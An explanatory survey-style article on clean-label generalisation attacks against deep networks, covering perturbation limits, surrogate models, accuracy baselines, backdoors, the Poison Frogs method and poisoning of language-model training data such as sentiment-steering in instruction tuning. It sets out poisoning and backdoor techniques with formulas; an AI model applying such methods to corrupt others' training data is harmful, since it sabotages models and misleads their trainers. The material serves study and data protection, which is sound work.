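# Clean-label generalisation attacks on deep networks and how they differ from dirty-label poisoning

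## Training data, labels and test accuracy

A generalisation attack changes a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model is inaccurate on new, unaltered data. The usual target is a deep network, the many-layered kind of model behind most image recognition. A clean-label attack changes only the inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, and each input keeps a label that a person would accept. In a dirty-label attack, some of the labels are wrong. In *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Yuan and Wu (2021) presented what they believed to be the first clean-label generalisation attack to work on deep networks about which the attacker knows nothing. They intended it to let people alter their pictures before publishing them, so that the pictures would be useless to anyone who added them to a training set without permission. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey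 of protective methods, discusses such pictures as "unlearnable examples".

Nearly all the evidence comes from image classification. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) still lists other types of data among directions for future research on Yuan and Wu's method.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image input is an array of numbers, the pixel values. TU Delft's *Course Notes GEO5017* divide image classification into three steps: gathering a training set of images, each with one of K labels; using it to learn what each class looks like; and judging the classifier by the labels it predicts.

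A neural network computes its predictions using many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. For each image, it outputs a probability for every label. The loss is a number that measures how badly this output fits the label attached to the image. The most common loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the attached label. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1. The attached label is the only information in the formula about what the image shows, so if a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", the loss falls as the network gives "dog" a higher probability.

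Training is a search for weights that make the average loss on the training set small. The standard tool is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient of the loss with respect to the weights)

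*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) calls stochastic gradient descent the main method for training neural networks. At each step, the method estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The network can learn any pattern in the training images that lowers the loss, whether it is the outline of a cat or an artefact produced by the camera.

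### Why accuracy needs a separate test set

Good results on the training images prove little, because the network may have memorised them or may rely on a pattern that new images lack. Practitioners therefore keep back a test set. Guerzhoy (2019), in *Training Machine Learning Classifiers*, tells students to leave it alone until the design process is over and to use a third portion of the data, the validation set, as a "mock" test for choosing between models. Without a validation set, developers who repeatedly test and adjust a model end up tuning it to the test set, which Fleuret, in *Proper evaluation protocols*, says to avoid "at all costs". Test accuracy is the share of test images that the finished model labels correctly.

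In a generalisation attack, a network may reach high accuracy on the altered training data and still mislabel unaltered images, as Hapuarachchi and Xiong point out. A trainer who tests the network on images held out from the same altered collection could miss the fault, because those images would carry the same alterations.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the ten classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000, both split equally among the classes, so random guessing gives a test accuracy of about 10%. The images are a subset of Tiny Images, a larger collection gathered from the web, and according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository their labels are more reliable than those of the full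 collection.

A poisoned network's test accuracy should always be compared with that of the same network trained on unaltered data, because this baseline varies widely. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and measured a test accuracy of 94.56%. A plain five-layer network in Yuan and Wu's experiments reached only 49.57% on the same data. A score of 40% after poisoning would therefore be a drop of about 10 percentage points for the five-layer network but about 55 for ResNet-18.

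When Fowl and colleagues altered all the training images, ResNet-18's test accuracy fell to 6.25%. A network that had learned nothing would score about 10% by guessing. To do reliably worse, ResNet-18 must have learned links between images and labels that mislead it on the test set.

### The perturbation limit and the projected gradient step

A perturbation is the change a poisoner makes to an input, and clean-label experiments cap its size. The usual cap on CIFAR-10, written ε, is 8/255. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels in red, green and blue), stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The cap lets every value move by up to 8 in either direction within that range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11. All 3,072 values may move by the full 8 at once. The cap is written as a fraction because software usually rescales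 the values to run from 0 to 1, where 8/255 is about 0.03.

This limit of 8/255 is better thought of as a convention. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, treat changes within it as imperceptible to people, based on earlier research. Fowl and colleagues use it as standard practice, but they describe in those terms a level half as large, calling 4/255 "almost imperceptible". Yuan and Wu allow 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255, on the higher-resolution photographs of ImageNet, and 0.3 on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

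Small changes do little harm if they are random. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison, random noise within the 8/255 limit brought ResNet-18 down only from 94.56% to 90.52%. The damage comes from choosing the direction of each change, and the usual way to choose it is the projected gradient step, which Mądry and colleagues used to alter inputs to trained networks. It reuses the machinery of training with the roles exchanged. Training holds the images fixed and moves the weights. A projected gradient step holds the weights fixed and moves the image. The poisoner computes how the loss would change with each colour value, moves every value a little in the direction that changes the loss as wanted, and clips back any value that has strayed outside the limit. In symbols,

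xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ ± α · sign(∇ₓL))

where xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values, and Π is the clipping. A plus sign raises the loss and a minus sign lowers it.

With a limit of 8 and steps of 2, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the earlier red value of 120 goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 if the gradient keeps pointing upwards. A fifth step would make it 130, but clipping returns it to 128. If the gradient's sign changes along the way, the value moves back down. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so a colour value with a weak influence on the loss moves as far as one with a strong influence.

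Mądry and colleagues took 7 gradient steps to alter each input when training networks to resist altered inputs, and 20 in their hardest test. Fowl and colleagues took 250 to alter each training image. Their changes raise the loss, whereas those of Huang and colleagues lower it, yet both can leave a network trained on the altered images with poor test accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that the procedure finds nearly the best changes available to it. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final loss values were similar. They conjectured that no method using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the procedure as the standard benchmark attack. But these findings concern the loss of a network with fixed weights, so an image that is nearly optimal in that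 sense may not do the most damage as training data.

### Tampering before training and tampering afterwards

An attacker can make the same small changes to data during training or to the inputs of a model already in use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the first a poisoning attack and the second an evasion attack. An input altered for evasion is called an adversarial example.

An evader must alter each input that the model is to get wrong, whereas a poisoner alters the training data, so that the finished model makes mistakes on images the poisoner has never handled. One of Mądry and colleagues' networks, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, labelled 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. When they altered the test images by projected gradient steps, its accuracy fell to 3.5%, although the network itself had not changed. In Fowl and colleagues' experiment, the test images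 were unaltered, and the network mislabelled them because its training data had been poisoned.

A poisoner also has limited control. Huang and colleagues assume that a data owner can alter images once, before upload, and cannot revise them later or interfere with training. The trainer chooses the network, the number of passes through the data and any other data to mix in.

### What the poisoner knows, and what a surrogate is for

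Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture (the arrangement of its layers). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query the model. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. Yuan and Wu adapt the terms to poisoning. Their white-box attacker knows the architecture and the exact weights after training, their grey-box attacker knows only the architecture, and their black-box attacker knows nothing about the model.

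The white-box setting is an odd fit for poisoning. Someone attacking a finished model might steal its weights, but when a poisoner starts work the weights do not yet exist, and their eventual values will depend on the poison. There is also no model to query. An owner who publishes pictures on the open web ordinarily works in the black-box setting, and may not even know the task. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) notes that a trainer may use leaked or public images for object detection or segmentation when the perturbations were designed against classification.

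Computing a projected gradient step requires a network. The poisoner doesn't know which network the trainer will use, so they use a surrogate model and hope that the perturbations will also work on other networks. Huang and colleagues call the surrogate the "source model", and Fowl and colleagues call it the "crafting model". Huang and colleagues used ResNet-18 as the surrogate and then trained different networks on the altered CIFAR-10 images. Test accuracy fell from 94.42% to 18.89% for ResNet-50, a deeper network in the same family, and from 95.04% to 20.25% for DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture.

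An attack built using one network does not always transfer to another. Yuan and Wu also tested an older method, the Return Favor Attack, with a small convolutional network as its surrogate. ResNet-18 trained on the altered data still reached 89.54% test accuracy, compared with 91.92% when trained on unaltered data.

Authors disagree about what counts as "black-box". Fowl and colleagues use the term for their experiments because the poisoner has no knowledge of the trainer's network. Yuan and Wu are stricter and classify one earlier method, Deep Confuse, as white-box because its design does not account for the unknown weights, even though its inventors had tested it on unfamiliar networks. The looser definition, which considers the poisoner's knowledge but not the method's design, is more useful for comparing results.

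### Intruders and data owners

An intruder may poison a training set to spoil somebody else's model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes outsiders who place corrupted data on the web for bots to collect, and others who can send corrupted examples directly to whoever is assembling the data. It cites a survey in which organisations feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

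The other is the owner of the data, who may not object to any particular model and only wants scraped copies to be useless. Yuan and Wu describe healthcare and music-streaming services with private or copyrighted material. Fowl and colleagues describe social media companies that want to protect their users' privacy and keep rivals from profiting from the data. For Huang and colleagues, the owner can be a single person posting a selfie, which must still look good enough for a profile picture.

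An intruder and a data owner would count different outcomes as success. If the trainer notices the altered images and discards them, the model is unharmed and the intruder has failed. Yuan and Wu observe that this may be good enough for the owner. An experiment in which altered data neither improves nor harms a model can therefore be a good result for owners, even though it is useless to intruders.

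Both intruders and data owners use these methods, so papers differ in what they call the people involved. Huang and colleagues call the data owner the "defender", while Yuan and Wu call a person doing the same thing the "attacker". Hapuarachchi and Xiong write of a "data owner" and an "unauthorized user", and Fowl and colleagues of a "poisoner" and a "victim". "Poisoner" is the most useful of these terms because it covers anyone who alters the data, whether intruder or owner, for whatever reason. The trainer is the person who then trains a model on that data.

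## What makes poisoning a generalisation attack

A poisoner who wants a model to generalise badly can only change the data beforehand and predict what training will make of it. Yuan and Wu write this as one optimisation problem inside another, a form that researchers had already used for simpler models:

choose (P, Q) from T to maximise L(f(X′; θ*), Y′)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(f(X + P; θ), Y + Q)

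The lower line describes training. X holds the training inputs and Y their labels, with one row for each example. P holds the changes to the inputs and Q the changes to the labels. f is the network, θ its weights, and L the loss. The trainer receives only X + P and Y + Q, and searches for the weights that fit them best, ending with θ*. Each label is a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the class. If cat is (1, 0) and dog is (0, 1), a row of (−1, 1) in Q changes a label from cat to dog.

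The upper line describes the poisoner's choice. X′ and Y′ are unaltered examples that the poisoner holds out to estimate how the model will perform on new data. Yuan and Wu held out 15% of each training set for this purpose and reported their results on the separate test set. T is the set of permitted changes. It specifies how much each pixel may change, which examples the poisoner can alter, and whether labels may change. Rows of P are zero for examples the poisoner can't alter, and all of Q is zero in a clean-label attack.

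Suppose a toy classifier labels photographs "night" or "day" by their brightness alone. Its training set has night photographs with brightness 10, 20 and 30, and day photographs with brightness 70, 80 and 90. The trainer averages each class and puts the threshold halfway between the two averages, at 50. A poisoner then brightens every training photograph by 35 but leaves the labels unchanged. The averages rise to 55 and 115, and the threshold moves to 85. The classifier gets every altered training photograph right, because the night ones now run from 45 to 65 and the day ones from 105 to 125. But it labels an unaltered day photograph with a brightness of 70 or 80 as "night".

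*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of the definition that rules out label changes. The poisoner may choose any data distribution within a distance ε of the original. To measure the distance, the examples of the two distributions are paired so that the largest gap within any pair is as small as possible, and that gap is the distance. Examples with different labels count as infinitely far apart, so changing labels would exceed the limit. The paper assumes that the trainer shuffles the examples. A poisoner might also exploit their order if the trainer treats the data as a sequence, but the paper leaves that case to future work.

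### Why support vector machines are easier to poison exactly

In the toy example, the poisoner can calculate the effect of a change without retraining. Brightening one photograph by 6 raises its class average by 2 and the threshold by 1. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used a similar shortcut on a much more capable classifier in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary and tries to leave a wide margin on both sides. Training it is a convex problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best possible one. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are a set of equations that describe this solution exactly. Biggio and colleagues differentiated these equations to find how the boundary shifts when one training point moves slightly. They then moved a poisoned point in small steps, each time in the direction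 that raised the loss on validation data.

They tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images for each pair. They added one image with a wrong label to each training set and adjusted its pixels. In the runs they show, this image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, a considerably larger increase than a wrong label caused without the adjustment.

Convexity makes the trainer's problem easy, but not the attacker's. The validation loss has many peaks as a function of the poisoned image, and the method climbs to a nearby one that may not be the highest. The attack also adds an example, whereas the poisoner in Yuan and Wu's formula alters existing ones.

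The loss of a deep network is not convex, so training can produce many different sets of weights, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the batches. The KKT conditions no longer identify a single solution, so the poisoner cannot substitute them for training. The alternative is to differentiate through the training run itself, in which every step depends on the previous step and on the poison. With batches of 128 images, a hundred passes through CIFAR-10 take about 39,000 steps. The poisoner would need the derivative of the final loss with respect to more than 150 million colour values, and would have to recompute it after every adjustment to the poison. Yuan and Wu say such calculations easily become intractable.

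They also cite two studies in which attacks computed for convex models failed to transfer to deep networks. But a simple surrogate can work if the poisoner does not try to solve the two-level problem. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, used only a linear classifier to compute perturbations that the classifier could easily match to labels. These perturbations reduced ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.11% to 12.77%.

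Other practical attacks on deep networks also solve easier problems. For instance, Huang and colleagues lower the training loss using a formula that contains no validation loss. The two-level definition is therefore best read as describing the poisoner's aim, and only an experiment can show whether an attack achieves it.

### Integrity and availability

A small change to the formula gives a different kind of attack, called an integrity attack. The poisoner replaces X′ with a few chosen inputs and Y′ with the wrong answers they want for them, then minimises the loss instead of maximising it. The poisoner has good reason to leave the model's other outputs unchanged, since a model that works normally attracts no suspicion. The best-known form is the backdoor, which makes a model err when an input carries a trigger such as a small patch.

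The distinction between integrity and availability attacks comes from computer security. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used the example of a program that learns to tell network intrusions from normal traffic. In an integrity attack, intrusions pass as normal. In an availability attack, the program misclassifies so many intrusions and so much normal traffic that it becomes unusable. Barreno and colleagues classified attacks separately by breadth, from "targeted" to "indiscriminate". A targeted availability attack makes the system unusable for one person or service, and an indiscriminate one makes it unusable altogether.

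Four years later, in *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) tied the terms "integrity" and "availability" more closely to the direction of the errors. In their account, integrity attacks work through false negatives, which let something harmful in, and availability attacks usually work through false positives, which block something harmless. In an availability attack, for example, an attacker might send spam padded with ordinary words so that a filter trained on it starts to block ordinary email. The researchers restricted this analysis to two classes and said that extending it to more was "not straightforward".

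A CIFAR-10 cat labelled "dog" is neither a missed intrusion nor a false alarm, so writers on image classification have kept the distinction between integrity and availability attacks but apply a different test. Yuan and Wu separate attacks that make the model perform poorly on validation and test data from attacks that let the poisoner manipulate its behaviour. They call the first kind generalisation attacks and mention in a footnote that security researchers call them availability attacks. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, use "untargeted", "indiscriminate" and "availability" interchangeably, and they class both targeted and backdoor attacks as integrity attacks. This is simpler than the 2006 scheme, but it has no place for a targeted availability attack.

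Sources disagree about whether integrity attacks lower test accuracy, but they are mostly describing different attacks. Hapuarachchi and Xiong write that integrity attacks lower test accuracy but leave validation accuracy unchanged. They have in mind attacks such as Poison Frogs, which aim at specific test images. If a poisoner makes a network mislabel one of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, test accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, and accuracy on a validation set without that image does not change. Huang and colleagues write that backdoors do not harm performance on clean data, and they reject backdoors as a way of protecting data for that reason. A backdoor that works only when a trigger is present should lower neither test nor validation accuracy, because unaltered images do not carry the trigger. In both cases, overall accuracy falls by little or nothing unless the poisoner has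 chosen many targets.

### "Delusive" attacks and "unlearnable" examples

"Delusive" originally described the labels, not the damage. *Paragraph*, a 2006 paper by Newsome, Karp and Song, used the word for an adversary who supplies correctly labelled examples and still prevents a program from learning an accurate classifier. The paper studied programs that learn to recognise computer worms. One such program collects samples of a worm, finds the byte strings they all share, and blocks any traffic that contains every one of those strings. The worm's author can mislead it by adding meaningless strings to most copies of the worm. Some of these strings will happen to appear in every sample collected, and the program will then block only traffic that contains them. Copies that lack even one of them get through.

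Newsome and colleagues calculated that the expected share of worms missed is 1 − p^(αpˢ), where α is the number of meaningless strings, p is the chance that a copy includes any given string, and s is the number of samples collected. With 400 strings and a probability of 0.995, a program that has collected 100 samples would require about 242 of the strings to flag a worm, and would miss about 70% of later worms. Every sample was a real worm, correctly labelled. Because the attack lets worms in, Barreno and colleagues would class it as an integrity attack.

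Tao and colleagues revived the word for deep networks and narrowed it to attacks that slightly alter correctly labelled examples to raise the test error. They credit Feng and colleagues with first showing that this could work on deep networks, using a 2019 method known as Deep Confuse. Yuan and Wu also claim to be first, which is compatible with this only because they classify Deep Confuse as white-box.

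Huang and colleagues introduced the term "unlearnable examples", which names the altered data from the owner's point of view. Liu and colleagues use it for the whole family of methods and list "availability attacks" (the term Fowl and colleagues use), "generalization attacks" and "delusive attacks" as synonyms. This is accurate for most recent work on images, but an availability or generalisation attack may also use wrong labels, as Biggio and colleagues did, while delusive attacks and unlearnable examples keep the labels correct.

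### Attacks on a single class

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. The recordings fell into six classes, including cars (84.4%) and trucks (2.7%). Dahme changed the label of 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) to "car". After training on the altered data, the network classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, but its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without poisoning.

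This is a dirty-label integrity attack. It shows how little overall accuracy can reveal about a rare class. If β is the share of test examples that belong to the class under attack, and the network does as well as before on all other classes, then

fall in overall accuracy ≤ β

because the worst that can happen is that every example in the class goes from right to wrong. For trucks the limit is 2.7 percentage points. A class with half of the examples could cost 50 points, so the same attack on a balanced two-class problem would leave a network no better than a coin toss.

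Dahme states that the bound holds for any method of attack, but it depends on the other classes being unharmed. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that they always are. When Dahme raised the poisoned share to 2%, the proportion of trucks labelled "car" was again 95.7%, but overall accuracy fell to 86.4%, so most of the extra errors must have been on other vehicles. The fall in accuracy may be ordinary variation between training runs. The description of this run also contains a mistake, since it gives 192 changed truck labels but only about 182 trucks in the training data.

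The unchanged accuracy of 87.6% is also odd. If the unpoisoned network had recognised the trucks, accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 points when poisoning made the network misclassify 95.7% of them. Dahme reports that the unpoisoned network labelled almost no trucks as cars, but not how many it labelled correctly. A program that labelled every vehicle a car would score about 84% on test data with the same mix of vehicles, so the network may have been poor at the rare classes from the start.

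Dahme also tried a backdoor, stamping a small bright square on the spectrogram (a picture of the sound's frequencies over time) of each relabelled truck. The network labelled 94.87% of trucks "car" whether or not they carried the square. The wrong labels alone caused these errors, so the attack did not work as the backdoor it was designed to be.

Huang and colleagues ran a clean-label experiment that is harder to categorise. They altered only the "bird" images in CIFAR-10's training set, but they altered all of them. When they added the same perturbation to every bird, the trained network mislabelled almost every bird in the test set. It did about as well as usual on the other nine classes and did not start to mistake other things for birds. Since birds are a tenth of the test set, this can lower overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with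 their own perturbations.

Huang and colleagues attacked the birds with a method they also use to ruin a whole dataset. They did not choose which wrong label the birds would receive, whereas the truck attack required the label "car". Their attack is best described as the targeted availability attack of 2006, which makes a system unusable for one group. In the two-level problem, it is a generalisation attack if X′ contains only birds, and a weak one if X′ contains all ten classes.

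The choice of test data matters more as the protected group gets smaller. Huang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition training set of 10,575 people. The network recognised new, unaltered photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. If everyone had the same number of test photographs, this would lower overall accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point, even though the 50 people would have most of the protection they wanted. Anyone who reports a generalisation attack should therefore say which unaltered data they used to measure accuracy.

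### Accuracy early in training and at the end

The definition also doesn't specify when to measure accuracy. Huang and colleagues gave each class of CIFAR-10 its own random pattern, which they added to every image in the class. A network trained on these images at first learned to classify unaltered ones, but its test accuracy collapsed after about 15 passes through the data. In another experiment, they put altered ships into CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Early in training the network recognised about 60% of unaltered ships, but by the end it could no longer recognise them.

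It makes more sense to let θ* stand for the weights the trainer would keep than to take it literally as the weights that fit the altered data best. On the literal reading, only the end of training counts, so the random patterns are a successful attack even though a trainer who stops after 15 passes has a usable model. If θ* is instead the weights the trainer would keep, success depends partly on the trainer's resources, because the trainer needs some unaltered images to test when to stop.

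Yuan and Wu address this concern with a setting, t, for the training step at which the perturbations should take effect. They tested the attack on networks that stopped training early. With t at 4,096, the test accuracy of their plain five-layer network on CIFAR-10 fell from 49.57% to 20.63%. With t at infinity, which corresponds to training that runs to completion, it fell only to 43.61%. A small convolutional network showed the same tendency, scoring 78.12% without poisoning, 40.52% with t at 8, and 65.59% with t at infinity. Perturbations designed for the exact solution of the trainer's problem were therefore much weaker against trainers who never reach that solution.

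### Two baselines for "lower accuracy"

The usual baseline, here called the full baseline, is the accuracy of a network trained on all the data before any of it is altered. Another reasonable choice is the reduced baseline, which is the accuracy of a network trained on the data left after the altered examples are removed.

The full and reduced baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10's training images, ResNet-18 reached a test accuracy of 86.85%. The full baseline was 94.95%, so the alterations lowered accuracy by about 8 points. The reduced baseline, from training on only the other 20% of the images, was 84.30%. By that comparison, the 40,000 altered images were nearly useless as training data, but they did no harm and even helped slightly.

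The right baseline depends on what would have happened without the attack. If an intruder tampers with images the trainer already has, the trainer would otherwise have used them intact, so the loss is measured against the full baseline. If the intruder adds new examples, as Biggio and colleagues did, the trainer would otherwise have done without them, so the reduced baseline is right. The reduced baseline also suits data owners, and Liu and colleagues use it to define unlearnability. They write that if 70% of a training set is protected, the network should perform as though it had trained on the other 30% alone.

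When the whole training set is altered, no clean data remain to train the reduced baseline, so it becomes random guessing. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers disagree on how to judge this case. Some, including Huang and colleagues, want accuracy as close to guessing as possible, while others, including Fowl and colleagues and Yuan and Wu, want it as low as possible. Liu and colleagues prefer accuracy close to guessing, because very low accuracy can be a sign that the network has learned a good deal. A network that labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat" scores zero on those two classes, but it can tell them apart perfectly, and anyone who notices can correct its answers by swapping the labels. Zero accuracy would still be the better result for an attacker as long as nobody noticed.

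The reduced baseline would also have been useful in the truck experiment. The 48 relabelled recordings were 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the trucks in the training data. Dahme compared the poisoned network with one trained on all the original labels, but not with one trained without those 48 recordings. The wrong labels may have caused nearly all of the damage, or some of it may have come from having about a quarter fewer trucks to learn from.

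## What counts as a clean label

In Yuan and Wu's formula, an attack is clean-label when Q, the table of label changes, contains only zeros. They chose to study such attacks because legitimate users can still use the altered dataset and its labels.

"Clean-label" has two definitions. Under the procedural definition, the poisoner never changes the labels. Under the semantic definition, every label still fits what a person sees in the example. Most clean-label attacks on images satisfy both. But if a poisoner replaces a photograph of a dog with one of a cat and keeps the label "dog", the attack is clean-label under the procedural definition and dirty-label under the semantic one.

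Some papers call a label clean if nobody changed it, and others if a human would judge it correct. Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues (2024), who tested 13 ways of making images unlearnable, use the term because these methods add noise to the images without changing the labels. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, require each altered example to have a correct label "as judged by a human labeler". Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, use each text's original label to distinguish the two kinds of attack. In a clean-label backdoor, the poisoner adds the trigger only to texts that already have the label the trigger is meant to produce. In a dirty-label backdoor, the poisoner takes texts from another class and relabels them, so a tweet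 full of hate speech may be marked as harmless.

The semantic definition is better because a network trains on pairs of inputs and labels, and a cat labelled "dog" has the same effect on the loss however the pair was produced.

### Why the definition needs a perturbation limit

Suppose the first row of a dataset holds a photograph of a cat labelled "cat", and the second a photograph of a dog labelled "dog". A dirty-label poisoner swaps the labels. Another poisoner may change only the images, but by any amount, and so swaps the images:

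P₁ = X₂ − X₁, P₂ = X₁ − X₂, Q = 0

Both poisoners produce the same two training examples, a cat labelled "dog" and a dog labelled "cat". Only the order of the rows differs, and trainers normally shuffle them. By moving images this way, a poisoner can imitate any dirty-label attack that keeps the number of examples in each class the same. They can imitate the rest by adding new pictures from outside the dataset. The condition Q = 0 therefore rules out almost nothing on its own.

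A perturbation limit stops the poisoner from turning the cat into the dog, because photographs of different animals differ by far more than the usual cap of 8/255. *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* (Chen, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) states that the bound keeps the perturbations imperceptible and the labels clean. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning poisoned training sets, likewise combines unchanged labels with changes too small to look anomalous to a human inspector.

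Researchers use the limit in place of human judgements, which they rarely collect. Fendley and colleagues explain that this assumes people who cannot see a change would not change their label either. They propose measuring "human label disagreement" directly, by counting the poisoned examples whose labels differ from the ones a person would give. (Their printed formula counts matches instead, so the result has to be subtracted from the number of poisoned examples.) With such a measure, researchers could report that 3% of an attack's poisoned examples have dirty labels, whereas they now have to call the whole attack clean or dirty.

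Whether a label stays correct does not depend only on the size of the change. Fendley and colleagues point out that adding the two-letter word "no" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Attackers who poison text therefore often substitute synonyms or rewrite whole sentences, which changes many characters but keeps the meaning. Large changes can also preserve the label of an image. Hapuarachchi and colleagues list one method that blurs images with a different random filter for each class, and another that alters a single pixel in every image. That pixel could change from black to white, which is thirty times the usual limit, without making a picture of a dog look like anything else.

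Even where the limit works as intended, it ensures only that the poisoner has made no label worse, not that the labels are correct. If an honest labeller has marked a dog as a cat by mistake, the label is still wrong after a small perturbation.

### Hard cases

The simplest way to make a label wrong without editing it is to replace the image. A poisoner can do this without access to the dataset, for instance by swapping the picture behind a web address after a labeller has seen the original. The attack is dirty-label because the trainer receives an image with the wrong label.

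Q has one row for each example in the original dataset, so it cannot describe the label of an example that the poisoner adds. Under the semantic reading, adding thousands of photographs of white cats on sofas, all labelled "cat", is still a clean-label attack, however badly the photographs represent cats in general. The perturbation limit does not apply, because the poisoner has not perturbed anything.

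The semantic reading is uncertain when an image is ambiguous. Suppose 70 people in 100 would call a blurred picture a cat and 30 would call it a dog. If the poisoner changes its label from "cat" to "dog", the attack is dirty-label on the procedural reading, but those 30 people would accept the new label. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) avoid the problem by assuming that a single function gives the right label for every input. They say it is unclear how best to define "clean-label" without some such assumption. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, studies a case they left open, in which random errors flip some of the labels. Its solution covers only one very simple family of classifiers, which split a line at a threshold, and the learner must know how the inputs are distributed.

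For ambiguous images, it helps to look at the whole collection. Honest labellers would mark about 30 in every 100 such images "dog". If a poisoner marks all 100 "dog", each label is defensible, but together they mislead the trainer about how people use the word. It seems right to call that dirty-label poisoning. A single "dog" label among them is within the range of honest disagreement.

Some networks train without any labels. In contrastive learning, for example, a network learns to represent two altered copies of the same picture similarly and different pictures differently. There is no Q to set to zero and no label for a person to check, so every attack is trivially clean-label and the term is best left out. Such training can still be poisoned. According to Hapuarachchi and colleagues, perturbations that raise a classifier's training loss proved ineffective against contrastive learning,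 and researchers then designed others specifically for it. If somebody labels unlabelled pictures from the web before training, the usual test applies.

Neither reading separates clean-label from dirty-label attacks in next-word prediction, the basic training task of large language models. The model sees the start of a text and must predict the word that follows, so the text supplies both input and target. Suppose a poisoner changes "Rome is the capital of Italy, and" to "Rome is the capital of France, and". The target after "capital of" is now "France", and "France" is also part of the input for predicting "and". The poisoner cannot alter the text without altering a target, so on the procedural reading every attack that edits words is dirty-label. But if a correct target is the word that comes next, "France" is correct in the altered text, and every attack is clean-label, including those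 that fill the training set with falsehoods. The important question for such data is whether a person would accept the text as true or appropriate, which is not a question about labels.

The distinction is useful again in instruction tuning, where each example pairs a request with a response and a person can judge whether the two fit. A review by Fendley and colleagues describes experiments in which Wan and colleagues tried to make language models associate James Bond or Joe Biden with positive sentiment. In the clean-label version, a text marked as positive had to be positive, such as "I like Joe Biden", while the dirty-label version had no such restriction. Clean labels were the least studied category in the review, appearing in 15 of its 65 papers.

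### From "delusive" to "clean-label"

The idea of misleading a learner with correct labels is older than the term "clean label". In 2006, Newsome and colleagues distinguished their "delusive" adversary from an earlier attack, in which Perdisci and colleagues got harmless network traffic into the pool of worm samples. A more accurate initial labeller would stop the earlier attack but not the delusive adversary, whose samples really are worms. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, wrote of "mistake-free" noise and called such attacks "defensible", because a poisoner can always claim that a correctly labelled example came from the same source as the others.

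*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) brought the term "clean-label" to deep networks. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker had some control over the labels. Such an attacker can easily cause a chosen error by adding the chosen image to the training set with the wrong label and letting the network memorise it. Shafahi and colleagues asked what a poisoner could do if a "certified authority" assigned every label.

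Their poisoner starts with two photographs. One is the target, such as a fish that the finished network should call a dog. The other is the base, an ordinary photograph of a dog. The poisoner then computes a third image that looks like the base to a person but resembles the target inside the network:

poison image = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target and b the base. The function f gives the network's activations in the layer just before its output, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared differences. A larger β keeps the poison image closer to the base in appearance. A labeller sees a dog in the poison image and labels it "dog". Training on that label shifts the network's boundary so that the poison image falls on the dog side. The target image of a fish has similar activations, so it tends to end up on the dog side too.

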